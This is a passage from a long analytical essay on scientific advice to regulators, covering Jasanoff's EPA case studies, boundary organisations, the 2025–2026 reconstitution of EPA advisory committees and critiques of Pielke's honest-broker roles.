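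Jasanoff described this process in 1987, in *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science*. During rule-making, opponents expose the weak points of a scientific claim, which threatens the authority of the scientists behind it. But the public will accept the final regulation as legitimate only if the agency can make a plausible scientific case for it. Scientists, officials and interest groups therefore compete over how to interpret the evidence and who has the right to interpret it.

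EPA went through this with its rules for identifying cancer-causing chemicals. In 1972 it relied on seven "cancer principles" to ban DDT. Pesticide companies kept taking the agency to court, and each case made it spell out more of its reasoning. It had seventeen principles by 1975, and by 1985 the White House science office had listed thirty-one. The added detail gave opponents more statements to attack and showed how much the agency was leaving to judgement. Its 1986 guidelines gave a standard model for estimating the risk from low doses, but allowed a different one if EPA judged that there was substantial evidence about how a chemical acted in the body.

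### Calling a question science or policy

Calling a question science or policy can determine who answers it. Velsicol, which made the pesticides heptachlor and chlordane, asked EPA to send its cancer principles to the National Academy of Sciences for review. EPA stressed that the principles were policy, and so a matter for the agency rather than the academy. Yet when it tried to ban the same two pesticides, it asked the judge to accept the principles as facts. According to Jasanoff, EPA took about ten years to describe its guidelines more honestly, as the work of both scientists and interest groups.

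EPA's critics also used the labels "science" and "policy". The political scientist R. Shep Melnick accused the agency of presenting policy as science when it set limits on air pollution. EPA maintained, despite the evidence, that there were thresholds below which pollutants did no harm. This made a limit look like a technical matter, and no official had to take responsibility for its cost. The White House budget office, which wanted lighter regulation, argued in 1991 that there was no accepted scientific basis for extrapolating meaningfully from test animals to humans. If so, EPA's scientists would have no special authority over estimates based on animal tests.

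Even careful people lost track of the line between government and independent scientific bodies. Norton Nelson, who later chaired the executive committee of EPA's Science Advisory Board, told a House subcommittee in 1983 that a cancer policy from government agencies alone would lack scientific credibility. He wanted a body such as the academy to write it. Moments later he praised a set of principles by a group of federal agencies, and a congressman pointed out that this group was also a government body.

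People also fought over vocabulary, and Jasanoff's 1987 paper on cancer regulation describes three groups of contested terms. The physicist Alvin Weinberg had introduced "trans-science" for questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. The term implies that scientists should not settle these questions alone. "Risk assessment" suggests a job for scientists, and "risk management" a job for officials. "Peer review" implies that only other experts may judge the work.

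In 1983 a committee of the National Research Council, the academy's research arm, told agencies to keep a clear conceptual distinction between assessing a risk and considering what to do about it (risk management). It also acknowledged that policy inevitably affects some of the choices in an assessment, and it rejected moving assessments to a separate scientific body. Jasanoff finds this inconsistent. The inconsistency is smaller than she suggests, because an agency can say which of its choices are scientific even if the same staff make the others too. But opponents can still dispute how the agency classifies them.

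If nobody accepts the line, regulation can stop. The Clean Air Act told EPA to control hazardous pollutants with an ample margin of safety, but the agency did not accept that any exposure to vinyl chloride was safe. In 1976 and again in 1985 it tried to avoid the problem by requiring the best available technology. An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued both times and forced it back to defining safety. After the second lawsuit EPA issued only one more standard of this kind before 1990. That year Congress ended the deadlock by replacing the question of what was safe, which science could not answer, with a requirement to use the best achievable technology for 189 pollutants.

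### How a committee's approval settles a dispute

An advisory committee can end such a dispute if enough of the people involved trust its members and accept the line it draws. EPA was slow to learn this. It first had Umberto Saffiotti of the National Cancer Institute refine its cancer principles, but critics thought he was too committed to regulation. In 1977, when a subcommittee of the Science Advisory Board was hostile to its proposed ozone standard, EPA took the proposal to another panel, led by a scientist known to favour stricter controls. In 1983 a House investigation revealed a "hit list" of scientists whom EPA staff had allegedly considered too pro-environment to appoint to the board.

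EPA handled its 1986 cancer guidelines better. The White House budget office had held them up, arguing that they would not tell decision makers enough about the uncertainties, and wanted to rewrite four of them. The Science Advisory Board reviewed and approved the guidelines, and supporters cited its approval as evidence that they were scientifically valid. EPA then published them without the budget office's changes. The guidelines still contained judgements about how cautious to be, but the board's approval allowed EPA to defend them as science. EPA also had help from a powerful House committee under Representative John Dingell.

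### Two models of advice, and serviceable truth

In *The Fifth Branch*, Jasanoff describes two popular explanations for bad regulation. Supporters of the technocratic model blame poor science and want independent scientists to have more control. Supporters of the democratic model think experts and officials have imposed their own values, and want citizens and interest groups to have more influence.

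The technocratic model needs a clear line between facts and values, but there was no such line in the disputes over cancer. Independent scientists have to make value judgements too. In 1990 the Science Advisory Board published *Reducing Risk*, which compared the environmental problems facing EPA. The scientists wrote that subjective values would always influence such rankings, and should. A headline in *Science* nevertheless announced that the agency was "Counting on Science". People took the exercise as scientific largely because an independent scientific body had done it.

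The democratic model has a different weakness. Its open proceedings let everyone challenge technical claims but gave nobody an accepted way to end the argument. David Bazelon, a federal judge, championed open argument about technical questions in environmental cases, and EPA's opponents had plenty of opportunities for it. Jasanoff concludes that transparency is of little use to a regulator whose factual claims can't withstand attack. Citizens can say which risks they are willing to bear, but someone still has to judge whether a rat study was sound.

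She suggests that advisers should aim for what she calls serviceable truth, which must meet scientific standards and support a reasoned decision. It must also assure the people at risk that nobody sacrificed their interests by waiting for a certainty science could not provide. Advisers can reach it only by negotiating with officials over what the evidence shows and what the decision requires. The idea is useful because it explains why an agency may stop collecting evidence before every doubt is resolved. But it provides no test for when the evidence is good enough, and a manufacturer could object that it includes the people who bear the risk but not those who would pay for the regulation.

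Some critics blame Jasanoff's field, science and technology studies, for a decline in trust, because it seems to treat every fact as a claim and every claim as merely political. Jasanoff and Simmet (2017), in *No Funeral Bells*, reply that this is unfair to the field. Jasanoff's own cases partly support this reply, since companies and agencies in them sometimes lose arguments because their evidence is weak. The cases are less helpful for judging whether a particular challenge is honest or tactical.

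### Carbon monoxide

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set national limits on common air pollutants, with an adequate margin of safety. In 1977 Congress added a standing committee of outside experts, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, to review the basis for those limits. One of its early subjects was carbon monoxide, which binds to haemoglobin and so reduces the oxygen the blood carries. People with heart disease are especially vulnerable, and the committee had to judge how little carbon monoxide could harm them.

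Much of the evidence on low doses of carbon monoxide came from Wilbert Aronow, an EPA consultant. He had measured how long patients with angina, a chest pain that comes on with exertion, could exercise before the pain started. The committee reviewed the science in 1979. The following year EPA proposed to keep its limit of 9 parts per million, averaged over eight hours, and to cut its one-hour limit from 35 parts per million to 25.

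Then people uncovered problems in Aronow's research, and in 1983 a panel of outside experts advised EPA not to rely on it. Anyone who wanted weaker limits, as many in the car industry did, could now argue that the limits had lost their scientific basis. EPA took the remaining studies back to the committee, which put the level of concern at about 3% of a patient's haemoglobin. The members treated setting this level as the scientific question and left EPA's administrator to decide how large a margin of safety to add. In 1985 EPA kept both of its existing limits and dropped its proposal for a stricter one-hour limit.

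Scientists outside EPA later did new experiments for the agency on patients with heart disease, at several medical centres. They published the results in 1989, and according to Jasanoff these caused no political controversy. The committee had helped EPA keep a defensible standard after the agency lost some of its most important evidence. But in 1979 the committee had missed the flaws in that evidence. Reviewers normally read a study's methods and results without inspecting the laboratory's records, so their approval doesn't guarantee that the data are sound.

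### Alar

Growers sprayed Alar on apple trees to stop the fruit from dropping early and to keep it red and firm. When processors heated the apples to make juice or sauce, some of the Alar broke down into another chemical, UDMH. Several studies had found tumours in animals exposed to Alar or UDMH, and in 1985 EPA proposed to ban Alar on food. By law it had to consult its pesticide advisers, the Scientific Advisory Panel. Congress had strengthened the panel's role in 1980, after EPA bypassed it when assessing the weedkiller 2,4,5-T.

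EPA wanted to know whether the animal studies supported its estimate of the cancer risk. The panel found them too flawed for any such estimate, and presented this as a scientific judgement. It had good grounds by the standards of research. But EPA also had to decide whether imperfect evidence was enough to keep a possible carcinogen out of children's food while someone ran better tests. That depended partly on how bad it would be to wait, which is a question of policy. The panel's verdict largely decided the policy question too, because it made it very hard for EPA to act. In early 1986 the agency gave up its plan for an immediate ban and required Uniroyal, the manufacturer, to do more tests.

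Environmental groups did not accept this outcome. In early 1989 the new tests began to show tumours in animals exposed to UDMH, and EPA said it would move towards a ban. Weeks later the television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast the Natural Resources Defense Council's warning that Alar endangered children. Parents panicked, some schools stopped serving apples, and Uniroyal stopped selling Alar for use on food in the United States that June. Two senators attacked the panel over its members' consulting work for the chemical industry.

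People still disagree about how dangerous Alar was in the amounts children ate, so the case does not prove that the panel misread the studies. Its advice failed because it left EPA with no decision it could defend to the public while the tests continued, and a television programme and frightened shoppers eventually did more than the panel to settle the matter.

### Formaldehyde

Formaldehyde, which companies use in many products, including plywood glue, causes cancer in rats. In 1981 EPA decided not to regulate it as a cancer risk and defended the decision by appealing to a "science court" made up mainly of industry experts and the agency's own staff. The arrangement seemed so favourable to industry that it caused an outcry.

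The industry later presented better evidence. Scientists at an institute funded by chemical companies had measured how much formaldehyde reached the DNA in rats' noses. When the air contained 2 parts per million, the amount was about a quarter of what a straight line from higher exposures would predict. If the same were true of people, EPA's usual method could greatly overestimate the danger at the low levels they normally breathe. EPA's scientists found the measurements suggestive, but did not think they were reliable enough to change the estimate.

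This time EPA took the question to its Science Advisory Board. The board was sceptical of the agency's motives and more open to the new science, so it asked for stronger support. EPA then convened an expert panel to examine the measurements. Jasanoff reports that the panel considered them an "important first step" but wanted further validation before anyone used them to estimate risk. The dispute was now about whether one set of measurements was ready to use, a question scientists could reasonably claim to answer. EPA kept its more cautious estimate, and the argument died down, at least for a while.

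### Why some advice held

EPA consulted outsiders about formaldehyde twice. It first used a science court, which looked like an ally of industry, and later the Science Advisory Board, which was independent enough to send EPA back for better support. The comparison is imperfect because EPA had new leaders and new evidence the second time, but it fits the other cases. The clean-air committee and the Science Advisory Board both kept working with EPA until it had an answer it could use, whereas the pesticide panel criticized the Alar studies and left EPA to deal with the consequences.

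Jasanoff also expects advisers to end a dispute only when it is fairly narrow and a well-defined group of experts has already studied it. Another of her examples is dioxin, a toxic chemical. European and Canadian regulators had long assumed that low doses were not risky, but EPA disagreed. Then an international meeting of scientists concluded that dioxin must bind to a receptor, a molecule in the body, before it can do any harm. EPA could now start on a new estimate of the risk without seeming to give in to industry, though it still planned to consult other agencies and the Science Advisory Board. No similar agreement ended the much broader argument over how to interpret animal tests.

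Agencies and Congress tried to show the advisers' independence through open meetings, balanced membership and joint funding. Jasanoff finds it ironic that people who wanted to keep politics out of science used political methods to do it. Those methods make sense if the advisers need to be credible to companies and campaigners as well as to other scientists.

Her cases are a limited guide to good advice. An argument can end with people accepting a wrong answer, as they did for a time with Aronow's results. Her cases also come from American agencies in the 1970s and 1980s, when companies and campaigners could challenge regulators at nearly every step. Advisers in a country with fewer lawsuits may find it easier to settle a question in private, but harder to convince outsiders that they settled it fairly.

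### Boundary organisations

The American political scientist David Guston wanted to know how scientists and politicians could maintain a working relationship for longer than the few days a committee meets. Around 2000 he developed the idea of a boundary organisation, a body that works between scientists and officials and is accountable to both. People from each side take part, along with professional staff who mediate between them, and they produce things both sides can use, such as a patent, a forecast or an agreed set of data.

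Guston started from a problem of delegation. A government pays scientists to do research that its officials cannot do, and those officials often cannot tell whether the work is honest or productive. One of his examples was the office at the National Institutes of Health that helps government scientists patent and license their discoveries. The scientists get help and some of the proceeds, while politicians get evidence that public research is producing something useful. Since both sides benefit, neither has much reason to take over the office.

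The Health Effects Institute, which did the later research on carbon monoxide, is a good example from regulation. EPA and the car industry founded it in 1980 and funded it jointly so that they could stop fighting over each other's studies. Its own advisory panels and review procedures kept both sponsors at a distance from the research. In 1986 the government's auditors reported that it was making progress in establishing itself as independent and credible. In 1989 Congress trusted it enough to give EPA $2 million for asbestos research on condition that the institute carry it out.

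Accountability to two sides also makes a boundary organisation vulnerable if one of them loses interest. The Office of Technology Assessment worked hard to be useful to both parties in Congress, but a new Republican majority closed it in 1995. Bodies that assess AI for governments likewise need both developers' cooperation and officials' trust.

### The EPA committees in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the members of EPA's Science Advisory Board and Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. According to The Hill's *EPA dismisses clean air, science advisory boards*, EPA's acting administrator called this a decision to "reset" them. EPA announced in March that it would seek nominations, but the seats stayed empty for about another year.

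EPA named a chair and six members to the new clean-air committee in *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee* (2026). Two of them work for state environmental agencies. *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026) reports that none is an academic researcher, although academics usually make up most of the committee. Two represent industry, and one belongs to a group that disputes mainstream climate science. The chair, Tony Cox, also led a bitterly contested review of the limits on soot during Trump's first term. The committee is likely to work on the limits for lead, ozone and nitrogen oxides.

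In April EPA appointed a chair and 36 members to its Science Advisory Board. *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Science Advisory Board* (2026) lists university affiliations for 21 of the 36. Five work for chemical or oil companies. Two of those five work for the chemical manufacturer Chemours, as E&E News' *Zeldin rebuilds Science Advisory Board* points out, and another member is a prominent critic of mainstream climate science.

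Earlier administrations had also replaced advisers. Under President Biden, EPA dismissed the clean-air committee in 2021 and chose seven members, including two Trump appointees it had just removed, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*. In the law firm Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026), a lawyer traces the wholesale replacements back to Trump's first term. He had once argued that courts would uphold an air-quality regulation if and only if it matched the clean-air committee's advice, but he now wonders whether judges will begin to doubt the committees' objectivity and defer to them less.

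People who favour the changes see the experts' power as the problem. *Bad Science Makes for Bad Government*, an essay in The American Mind about an earlier fight over the clean-air committee, argues that the real issue is how government should limit experts' discretion. Cox had criticised letting scientific experts decide which research should shape regulation. But someone has to choose the studies, and if each president picks the members, a new chair has no better claim to neutrality than the old one. On Jasanoff's account, a committee's approval helps an agency only while the agency's opponents accept the committee. A committee that changes with every election will struggle to win that acceptance, even if its advice is sound.

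Other EPA committees also had seats to fill. In April 2026, of the 19 seats on the committee that reviews the agency's assessments of industrial chemicals, one was vacant and ten had terms about to expire, according to Mondaq's *EPA Seeks Comments On Candidates For SACC Membership* (2026). The terms of the children's health committee's members had ended in February, and EPA missed its own deadline of 1 March for replacing them. In July, *EPA's children's health advisory committee languishes* (Borst, 2026) described that committee as defunct, although the administration had given it a part in its own children's health strategy. On 30 September, when the committee had not met for more than a year, former members were still asking EPA to restore it, in *Former CHPAC members urge EPA to restore Children's Health Protection Advisory Committee* (2026).

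## Does the four-role scheme survive its critics and the evidence?

Jasanoff found that the EPA committees she studied worked out the line between science and policy as they went along, and she later used that finding against Pielke. In *Speaking Honestly to Power* (2008), her review of *The Honest Broker*, she called his mission honest and deeply felt but thought he had failed in it because his account of science advice was too simple. Several other reviewers liked the book much more. The political theorist Mark Brown (2008), in *Minerva*, called it an accessible and stimulating guide. Jasanoff's objections seriously weaken Pielke's test for choosing a role, but they have much less force against his rule that advocates should admit to being advocates.

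### Issues that change category

Pielke's tornado and abortion examples separate issues that knowledge can settle from issues it can't. Jasanoff objects that researchers keep moving issues from one group to the other. Biologists have found that skin colour is not associated with significant differences in ability or behaviour, so she thinks racial discrimination is no longer a matter of values alone. Climate scientists have changed how people see habits that burn a lot of carbon. Reprogrammed cells might end the dispute over stem cells by giving researchers a substitute for embryos.

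Race is a poor example. Discrimination would be wrong even if biologists had found average differences between groups, so the biology removed an excuse for it without settling the moral question. Climate scientists did change what people thought was at stake, but people who accept their findings still disagree about who should pay. The stem-cell example is the best of the three, though Pielke could cite it in support of his own view, because the biologists offered both sides a new option, as the inventors of substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons did.

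Pielke had already made a similar point with Daniel Sarewitz in *Response to Lövbrand and Öberg* (2005), a reply to two other critics. Sarewitz and Pielke argued that people act on a contentious issue when one side gains enough power to impose its agenda, or when someone finds an option that both sides prefer to continued conflict, and rarely because they have come to share a philosophy. On this account, new knowledge often helps by changing what people can do, without bringing their values closer together.

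An adviser can reapply Pielke's test if research moves an issue from one group to the other. Jasanoff's objection still leaves a harder problem, because advisers themselves help to classify the issue, as EPA's pesticide panel did when it treated Alar as a question about the quality of animal studies. An adviser who uses the test should therefore say how she classified the issue and why, so that others can object.

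### When advisers narrow the choice

Pielke wants more experts to clarify or widen the options. Jasanoff replies that scientists sometimes serve the public better by narrowing them, especially in intractable value conflicts, such as those over abortion, stem-cell research and the teaching of evolution. Her main example is the British committee on embryo research, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984. The committee drew a line at 14 days, so that researchers could experiment on younger embryos under state regulation, but not on older ones. Jasanoff thinks that when experts negotiate such a consensus, they can take the politics out of a conflict that others have been unable to resolve.

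The primitive streak, the first sign of where the body's axis will be, appears at roughly fourteen days. That gave the committee a convenient place to draw a line, but no experiment could show that an embryo acquires a new moral status on the fifteenth day. The members had to find a limit that people with very different beliefs could accept.

A committee like this fits Pielke's scheme. A body that recommends one policy and gives its reasons is an open issue advocate, and Parliament still made the decision when it wrote the limit into law in 1990. The committee also gave politicians a third option besides banning the research and leaving it unregulated, so it expanded their choices before recommending one.

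The example counts against Pielke's wariness of advocacy by official bodies. He criticised the national science academies for endorsing a programme on climate change in 2005, yet Warnock's committee endorsed a policy that appears to have worked well. But the government had asked the committee for a recommendation, and its members included people from outside science. A body of scientists speaking for science would find it harder to claim the same legitimacy. One success also can't show how often narrowing the options works, and experts may make a conflict worse if they agree on a compromise that the public rejects.

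Jasanoff makes a related defence of climate scientists who supported the Kyoto Protocol. Pielke complained that they had narrowed the debate when their knowledge was compatible with many other policies. Jasanoff answers that scientists could reasonably support Kyoto because a treaty is only a starting point, which keeps countries talking and can change a great deal over time. This is a good political argument, but it is not a finding of climate science. Scientists who supported the treaty for this reason would have been open advocates if they had said so, and stealth advocates if they had said only that the science required it.

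### Values inside the science

Jasanoff also thinks Pielke has misunderstood what scholars in her field dislike about the linear model. They object when scientists take for granted the values embedded in their work, for example in their choice of what to study and how. They don't deny that science should sometimes constrain policy, and they see nothing intrinsically wrong with research that ignores its possible uses. In one sense, she adds, everybody accepts the linear model, because it is better to act with relevant information than without it.

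Pielke and Jasanoff make different criticisms, and both can be right. Pielke objects to the step from facts to policy, while Jasanoff is concerned with how scientists arrived at the facts, because they made choices along the way that other people may want to question. Pielke includes her point in his stakeholder model but does not apply it to the science arbiter, who is supposed to give purely factual answers. An arbiter who decides that a study is too weak to use has also judged that wrongly relying on it would be worse than wrongly excluding it.

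Jasanoff wants more democratic accountability in how experts collect and assess information, so that these choices are open to scrutiny. She cites *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 National Research Council report that recommended combining analysis with deliberation. Lövbrand and Öberg had earlier proposed a milder remedy, in which scientists and the users of their results would discuss the limits of scientific advice more philosophically. Sarewitz and Pielke doubted this, replying that most natural scientists would have neither the time nor the incentive to learn science studies, and might not like what they learned. They preferred practical reforms that work with what people already believe about science.

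That is a fair answer to a plan for educating scientists, but a weaker one to Jasanoff, because outsiders can question a scientist's choice of method whether or not the scientist has read any sociology.

Her defence of John Holdren is less persuasive. She suggests that when he attacked Bjørn Lomborg's book, he may have been defending the balanced consensus that experts reach in committees. Such a committee earns some authority if its members represent a fair range of views. But Holdren was writing under his own name in a magazine's set of attacks on the book, and that set had none of the balance she requires of a committee.

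### Who sets the democratic tests?

Jasanoff's argument depends on expert committees passing "democratic tests of balance and fair representation", and people disagree about what those tests should be. In *A Democracy Paradox in Studies of Science and Technology* (2011), Eva Lövbrand, Pielke and Silke Beck asked where scholars of science get the standards they apply to other experts.

Many of these scholars want citizens to take part in expert discussions. They often justify this with deliberative democracy, the theory that a decision is legitimate if the people it affects could accept it after free and reasoned discussion. Lövbrand, Pielke and Beck examine a report for the European Commission, *Taking the European Knowledge Society Seriously*, which borrows from this theory but also celebrates diversity and dissent. They find these two positions in tension. If the theory doesn't support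 the report's proposals, supporters of those proposals have to show from experience that wider participation makes decisions more legitimate. The three leave open whether science studies has enough evidence for that.

Speaking only for himself, Pielke goes further and says that scholars nearly always argue for deliberation on their own authority, without having put that argument to any deliberation. He thinks they should look to other conceptions of democracy instead.

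The argument has some force against Jasanoff, who does not say who should decide whether a committee is balanced. At EPA, successive administrations have each claimed to be improving the balance of the same committees. But Pielke faces the same difficulty. He takes from Schattschneider a view of democracy in which experts set out the options. Jasanoff remarks that "guided democracy" would be a better name for it, and it is reasonable to ask who authorised the experts to do the guiding.

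### Brokers of scientific alternatives

Jasanoff agrees with Pielke that governments need more honest brokers, but she wants them to be "honest brokers of scientific alternatives" who disclose what they don't know and how uncertain they are.

Suppose a town has to decide whether to allow a mobile phone mast beside a school. Jasanoff's broker would explain how competent scientists differ in reading the evidence. Most reviewers find no convincing sign of harm at normal exposures, while some researchers think long-term harm remains possible. Pielke's broker would then compare the town's options, such as accepting the mast under existing limits, moving it, or measuring exposure in the classrooms.

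Jasanoff's version keeps scientists closer to what they know. An epidemiologist has no special knowledge of what it costs to move a mast, although Pielke can answer that the committee should include an engineer who does. But her version leaves the town without a comparison of its options, so councillors may have to get one from the phone company or campaigners.

It also fits awkwardly with her own research. She showed in case after case that people negotiate what counts as science. Yet advisers who must confine themselves to scientific alternatives need to know where science ends. A panel that says the data are too weak and calls for better tests may be giving a scientific opinion or recommending a policy of delay.

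### Choosing which options to list

Nobody can list every option. A council that can adopt or reject each of ten measures has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible packages, before considering how strict each measure should be or when it should start. A committee can't compare them all, so it has to drop most of them as too expensive, impractical or unlikely to work. Those decisions are partly value judgements, since the treasury may consider a measure too expensive when the people it would protect think it is well worth the money.

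Adding options is not neutral either. A committee that adds "wait five years for better evidence" to its list helps whoever benefits from the present rules.

In his review *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* (2008), Bruce Smith called the honest broker a unicorn, because nobody is free of institutional interests, agendas and prior values. He also found the roles hard to apply to real organisations. Pielke accuses the IPCC of stealth advocacy and recommends broad committees as a safeguard against it, but Smith points out that the IPCC is already a broad committee. Smith could not tell whether it was a broker that sometimes failed in that role or a body that played different roles in different parts of its work. Pielke can accept the second description, but he then has to assign roles to particular chapters and statements rather than to the whole organisation.

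In his later account, Pielke requires less of the broker than Smith supposed. He writes that people get caught up on the word "honest", but that what matters is a commitment to clarify what a government could do. A committee whose members have strong values can still keep that commitment. It can publish its reasons for including some options and dropping others, and let outsiders propose more. Readers can then dispute the list, which they cannot do if the committee presents it as complete.

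Pielke says little about how to do any of this. Kevin Currey and Susan Clark considered this the book's biggest shortcoming, though they admired the rest, in a review that Pielke excerpted in *Review of The Honest Broker in Policy Sciences* (2009). He had given the Office of Technology Assessment, the European Enquete Commissions and Britain's Foresight process as examples of brokers. Currey and Clark wanted to know how these bodies had improved decisions and how similar committees could fit into existing law and politics.

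An adviser may also be useful without being disinterested. At a conference in Washington in 2003, Smith asked the Republican and Democratic staff directors of a congressional science committee whom they turned to most often for scientific advice. Both said their favourite lobbyist. Lobbyists answered quickly, knew what Congress needed and presented both sides fairly, because inaccurate information would ruin their reputations. Two people's opinions are weak evidence, and such advice may leave out groups that can't afford a lobbyist. Still, their answers suggest that someone with an open interest and a reputation to protect can do part of a broker's job.

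### Thoughtful partisans

Dotson would go further and ask scientists to be "thoughtful partisans". He takes the idea from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who believed that no analyst had the time, information or value-free perspective to identify the correct policy. Thoughtful partisans admit which interests and values their work serves, as Pielke's open advocates do, but they use it to help opposing groups solve a problem together rather than to narrow the public's choice. In this process, which Lindblom called mutual adjustment, groups bargain, change their aims and form new alliances, and may reach an outcome without any official deciding on it.

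Dotson's main example is the Toxics Use Reduction Institute in Massachusetts, where firms pay fees for using toxic chemicals. Fees alone might tempt a firm to hide what it uses, or to switch to a less familiar chemical that is just as dangerous. The institute's scientists therefore help firms find affordable alternatives and plan the change. Some firms that had been opponents came to support safer chemicals. The scientists also avoided the long fights over proof that delayed the EPA, because they could help firms without first establishing exactly how dangerous each chemical was.

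This is closer to brokering than its name suggests, since the institute's scientists spend much of their time finding new options. The main difference is that they openly favour one goal, using fewer toxic chemicals. Dotson concedes that mutual adjustment tends to produce gradual change. It also needs opponents who can keep bargaining and correct their mistakes, so it is less suitable for a single irreversible decision.

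In *The Politicization of Expertise*, Pielke blames part of the trouble between experts and the public on experts who became overt partisans, with political agendas far from the values of most Americans. That worry applies only partly to Dotson's proposal, because a scientist who helps a chemical firm and its critics reach an agreement is a very different kind of partisan. People who dislike the agreement may not see the difference, however.

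### Thirty-two experts on electromagnetic fields

Pielke's critics and defenders have mostly argued from theory and selected cases. Spruijt, Knol and colleagues (2014), in *Roles of scientists as policy advisers on complex issues*, reviewed research from several disciplines on what shapes an adviser's role. They found well-developed theories but little evidence for them. The six main influences suggested in the literature were the type of issue, the position of science in society, and the expert's type of knowledge, core values, employer, and ability to learn and change their mind.

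Spruijt and colleagues (2015), in *Different roles of electromagnetic field experts when giving policy advice*, then asked advisers directly. Power lines, household appliances and mobile phones produce electromagnetic fields. Scientists generally consider the evidence of harm from everyday exposure weak, but some studies link low-frequency fields to childhood leukaemia, and the long-term effects remain uncertain. Experts who read the same research give governments different advice.

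The researchers emailed the 50 most published authors on the subject and asked them to nominate experts, including people known for advising on policy. Of the 97 people named, 32 took part. Each received 38 statements about giving advice, for example that experts should keep their personal values separate from it. Participants first sorted the statements into agree, disagree and neutral piles, then ranked them from +4, complete agreement, to −4, complete disagreement. The method, called Q methodology, allowed only a set number of statements at each score, so nobody could agree completely with everything. The researchers then compared the rankings statistically, found four groups of people who thought alike, and named each group.

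| Group | Experts | View of policy on electromagnetic fields | View of the adviser's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early warners** | 13 | Inadequate, with more research and precaution needed | Be open about methods, disagreements among experts and personal preferences |
| **Pro-science experts** | 10 | Monitoring is enough | Base policy entirely on the best science and keep personal values out |
| **Status quo experts** | 6 | Adequate, with monitoring | Answer policymakers' questions, keep personal values out and be humble about science |
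| **Issue advocates** | 3 | Did not share the early warners' objections, and proposed few measures | Recommend the best option and work closely with policymakers and others |

Some of this fits Pielke's scheme. The status quo experts, who answered policymakers' questions but did not think they should approach politicians themselves, resemble science arbiters. The pro-science experts held something like the linear model. Their rankings were quite similar to the status quo experts' (a correlation of 0.58), so the two groups may hold versions of one outlook. Spruijt and colleagues took the name "issue advocate" from Pielke, but noted that it did not mean exactly the same thing in their study.

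The early warners, the largest group, have no clear place in Pielke's table. They wanted stricter policy, as an issue advocate might, but they also wanted experts to reveal their disagreements and their own preferences, which an advocate trying to win would often avoid. Perhaps they come closest to the open advocate he admires, but they were less inclined than the issue advocates to start working with the people affected.

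The study found no group of honest brokers. This is weaker evidence against Pielke than it may seem, because the researchers counted a group only if at least three experts fit it closely, so one or two brokers among the 32 would not have counted. The study also questioned individuals, while Pielke expects brokers to be committees.

The study is more troubling for Pielke's test. When participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the health risks were highly uncertain, the pro-science experts averaged 1.9 and the early warners 3.5. Pielke treats uncertainty as something an adviser can check before choosing a role, but these experts disagreed about how much of it there was, and their answers were associated with their views of the expert's job. Seeing more uncertainty may lead experts to favour precaution, or the influence may run the other way, and the study can't show which.

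The choice of statements may also have produced some of this link. At least five of the 38 were about whether the research and regulation on electromagnetic fields were sufficient, so the experts sorted themselves by their views on the policy as well as by their views on how an adviser should behave.

The sample was small, and three issue advocates are too few to support any general claim. Almost all the participants from outside Europe were early warners, which could be chance. Spruijt and colleagues also thought that worried scientists might be overrepresented. They repeated the analysis with another common method, which used only 25 of the 32 rankings. Three groups stayed much the same, and the fourth seemed to split in two. The participants were also describing their own views, which may differ from what they do when a minister asks for advice.

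In a later pilot study, *Expert views on their role as policy advisor*, Spruijt, Knol and colleagues (2018) compared experts on electromagnetic fields with experts on fine-particle air pollution and on antibiotic-resistant bacteria. They found that experts' views of their role depended partly on their field, so the four groups from 2015 may not appear in the same form elsewhere.

### How much choice an adviser has

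Karin Ingold and Muriel Gschwend (2014) looked for an explanation in the politics around scientists. They used the advocacy coalition framework, a theory in which people with shared beliefs about a policy, from officials to campaigners, work together against rival coalitions. As Ingold (2018) summarises their typology, scientists tend only to provide information when one coalition dominates and there is little conflict. When there is more conflict, they can act as brokers or advocates like anyone else in politics.

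Ingold and Gschwend's account broadly agrees with Pielke's test, which also assigns arbiters to the easy cases and advocates or brokers to the hard ones. But Pielke tells scientists which role to choose, while Ingold and Gschwend describe the roles scientists take on in different political settings. If the setting mostly determines the role, a scientist's intentions matter less than Pielke thinks. Another difficulty is that a lack of open conflict may mean either that everyone shares the same values or that one coalition has shut its opponents out. In the second case, an arbiter who only answers the questions she receives is helping the coalition in charge, and she would not learn this from Pielke's test.

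The Dutch environmental assessment agency, PBL (2014), studied its own researchers and found that their roles depended on whether a project was meant to set the political agenda and on how poorly defined the policy problem was. The agency also discussed whether one researcher could combine several roles.

People who work with scientists may want a role that Pielke's table leaves out. In the early 2000s, Denise Lach and colleagues surveyed ecological scientists, land managers, interest groups and members of the public in the American Pacific Northwest. They found broad support for scientists who work closely with managers to build research into decisions. Such scientists do more than answer questions, but they need not campaign for a policy or set out every option.

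Smith thinks Pielke exaggerates the importance of scientists' choices. In his view, staff members, officials, journalists and politicians do far more to determine what happens to scientists' advice. He adds that the American government now has many "scientific middlemen", who interpret research for policymakers. *Knowledge Brokers at the Science-Policy Interface* (Bortolus et al., 2025) describes a similar intermediary, who is needed partly because researchers and policymakers often understand the same words differently.

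Scientists can still affect whether anyone uses their advice. Rietig (2014), in *'Neutral' experts?*, studied the United Nations climate negotiations between 2009 and 2011 to learn when government representatives considered expert input useful. Deep knowledge mattered, but so did long involvement in the negotiations, good contacts and an entrepreneurial approach to policy. A science arbiter who waits for a question may therefore have less influence than an equally knowledgeable expert who has spent years getting to know the negotiators.

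## Can an adviser keep value judgements out of the advice?

Pure scientists and science arbiters can leave policy choices to others only if they can report facts without judging what matters. Many scientists believe they can, including the experts on electromagnetic fields who wanted to keep personal values out of their advice. Philosophers have argued about whether this is possible since the 1950s, mainly because of inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

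### Rudner's argument

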